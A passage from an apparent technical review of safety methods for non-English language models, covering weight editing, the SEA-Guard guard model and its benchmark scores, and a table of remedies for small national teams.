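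The Swahili results may be less reliable because GPT-4o judged the answers, and in a check of 200 answers it agreed with humans on 96.5% overall but only 80% in Swahili. Nearly all the published rates are whole numbers, which suggests that each test used about 100 prompts per language. LASA was also weaker on a set of prompts that only hinted at their harmful meaning, with an ASR of 11%, compared with 4% for ORPO.

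General ability did not decline. Llama's average score over three tests rose from 53.2 to 53.8 in English and from 40.2 to 41.1 in other languages. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the models refuse more harmless requests. People who download only the model's weights would probably lose much of the benefit, because the interpreter has to run alongside the model.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) instead edits the model's weights, so the edited model needs no extra component. On 313 harmful prompts, Llama 3.2 1B's unsafe answers fell from 149 to 81 in Japanese and from 104 to 38 in Indonesian. They fell only from 179 to 144 in Bengali and rose from 109 to 115 in Hebrew. Across all eight languages, the average number of unsafe answers fell by about 34.

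### Guard models and local knowledge

A guard model leaves the assistant unchanged and can screen prompts, answers or both. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) built one for Southeast Asia because they thought guards trained on translated English data missed local harms. SEA-Guard comes in versions with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters, all based on models that already handled the region's languages well.

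Its training data are almost entirely synthetic. A language model first writes guidelines for a topic, such as food, festivals or politics in a particular country. SEA-LION v4 then writes prompts from the point of view of an imagined local person, and four models write the answers.

To label each prompt and answer, a model reasons about it ten separate times and picks one of five levels each time, from safe (0) to harmful (1). The score is the average:

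h = Σ (severity of level × share of the ten votes)

A text is labeled safe if its score is below 0.33, harmful if it is above 0.66, and sensitive in between. For example, if five votes are for the level at 0.75, three for 1 and two for 0.5, the average is 0.775, so the text is labeled harmful. Repeating the reasoning lets borderline cases show up as disagreement among the votes, whereas a single pass might be overconfident.

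Further checks removed examples that didn't match the intended country or safety level. The team also discarded examples that a simple word-counting program could classify with confidence, since these might teach the guard to rely on particular words. This left 870,000 examples per language. Native speakers reviewed 3,200 examples and found the safety label correct in about 92%, although some of those were awkwardly written. Most of the poor examples were in Burmese.

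Few small teams could repeat this method, because each example went through five separate classifications with ten rounds of reasoning each, which comes to about 50 million model runs for a million examples. The method also depends on a model with enough knowledge of the region to write and label the data, in this case SEA-LION.

The table gives AUPRC scores for SEA-Guard and three general guards on SEA-SafeguardBench in the Southeast Asian languages. Higher scores are better.

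| Guard | Prompts: general | Prompts: written by local people | Prompts: cultural content generation | Answers: general | Answers: cultural content generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.4 | 95.6 | 44.1 | 86.9 | 65.2 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 82.5 | 96.0 | 59.4 | 78.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 91.0 | 98.0 | 47.6 | 89.7 | 71.1 |
| SEA-Guard 8B | 93.0 | 98.6 | 59.0 | 89.0 | 71.3 |
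| SEA-Guard 12B | 93.6 | 99.0 | 61.7 | 89.4 | 73.2 |

SEA-Guard's clearest advantage over Qwen3Guard is on prompts that require knowledge of local norms, where its 8-billion-parameter model scores 11 points higher than Qwen3Guard's model of the same size. The two score about the same on answers. Google's ShieldGemma, which is over three times the size of SEA-Guard 8B, matches it on the cultural prompts but does much worse on answers. Even SEA-Guard 12B scores far below perfect on the cultural prompts.

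The comparison probably favours SEA-Guard somewhat, because the same group designed the benchmark and the training data, using similar cultural topics and the same three safety labels for both. But SEA-Guard also held up better than Qwen3Guard when testers slightly disguised harmful prompts. In early trials, adding general safety data made SEA-Guard worse at recognising culturally sensitive material, so a service in the region might want to run a general guard as well.

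A high AUPRC score doesn't show how many ordinary users a guard would inconvenience. If 1% of 10,000 chatbot requests are harmful, a guard that catches 90% of those but also blocks 2% of the harmless ones would stop 90 harmful requests and 198 harmless ones. More than two thirds of the blocked requests would be harmless. An operator can raise the threshold to block fewer harmless requests, but more harmful ones would then get through.

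A guard can replace some of the assistant's own refusals when the operator controls the service. The operator can choose one that works in the language, adjust it for a bank or a school, and update it without retraining the assistant. Like Rakuten's guardrails, it doesn't come with the assistant's weights. It also can't make the assistant give a safe and useful answer to a borderline question. Screening adds delay and requires more computing, and SEA-Guard 12B is larger than some assistants, such as Typhoon-S. Tasawong and colleagues measured how well their guard classifies text, so it is still unclear how much safer it would make a national assistant in use.

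### Options for a small national team

The table shows what a small team could do with each remedy. "Native data" means prompts and answers that speakers of the language wrote or carefully checked. Nearly all of these remedies had uneven results across languages, so even a team that trains on no safety data in its language needs some native prompts, both harmful and harmless, for testing.

Only refusal training has been tested directly for safety on a released language-specialized assistant in its own language, and that evidence comes from PLLuM's developers. Microsoft's researchers tested weight merging on their Chichewa and Māori models, but measured only bias and toxicity in English. The experiments with layer swapping, LASA and weight editing all used general-purpose assistants or versions that the researchers tuned themselves.

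| Remedy | No safety data in the target language | Translated data | Native data | Tested on a released specialized assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions in the prompt | Can use at once | Helps compare wordings | Helps compare wordings more reliably | No |
| Refusal training | Can train in English, but transfer is unreliable | Can train in the target language | Can also cover local harms and phrasing | Yes, PLLuM in Polish |
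| Merging with the parent's assistant | Can use if the weights match | Not needed for merging | Not needed for merging | Partly, with English tests only |
| Layer swapping | Can use English safety examples | Could add to the safety expert's training, but untested | Could add to the safety expert's training, but untested | No |
| LASA | Can train on other languages | Could add the target language, but untested | Could add the target language, but untested | No |
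| Existing guard model | Can use if it handles the language | Helps set the threshold | Helps set the threshold and find cultural gaps | No, only as a separate classifier |
| New guard model | Not practical | Can train one, but it may miss local harms | Best option, but expensive | No, only as a separate classifier |
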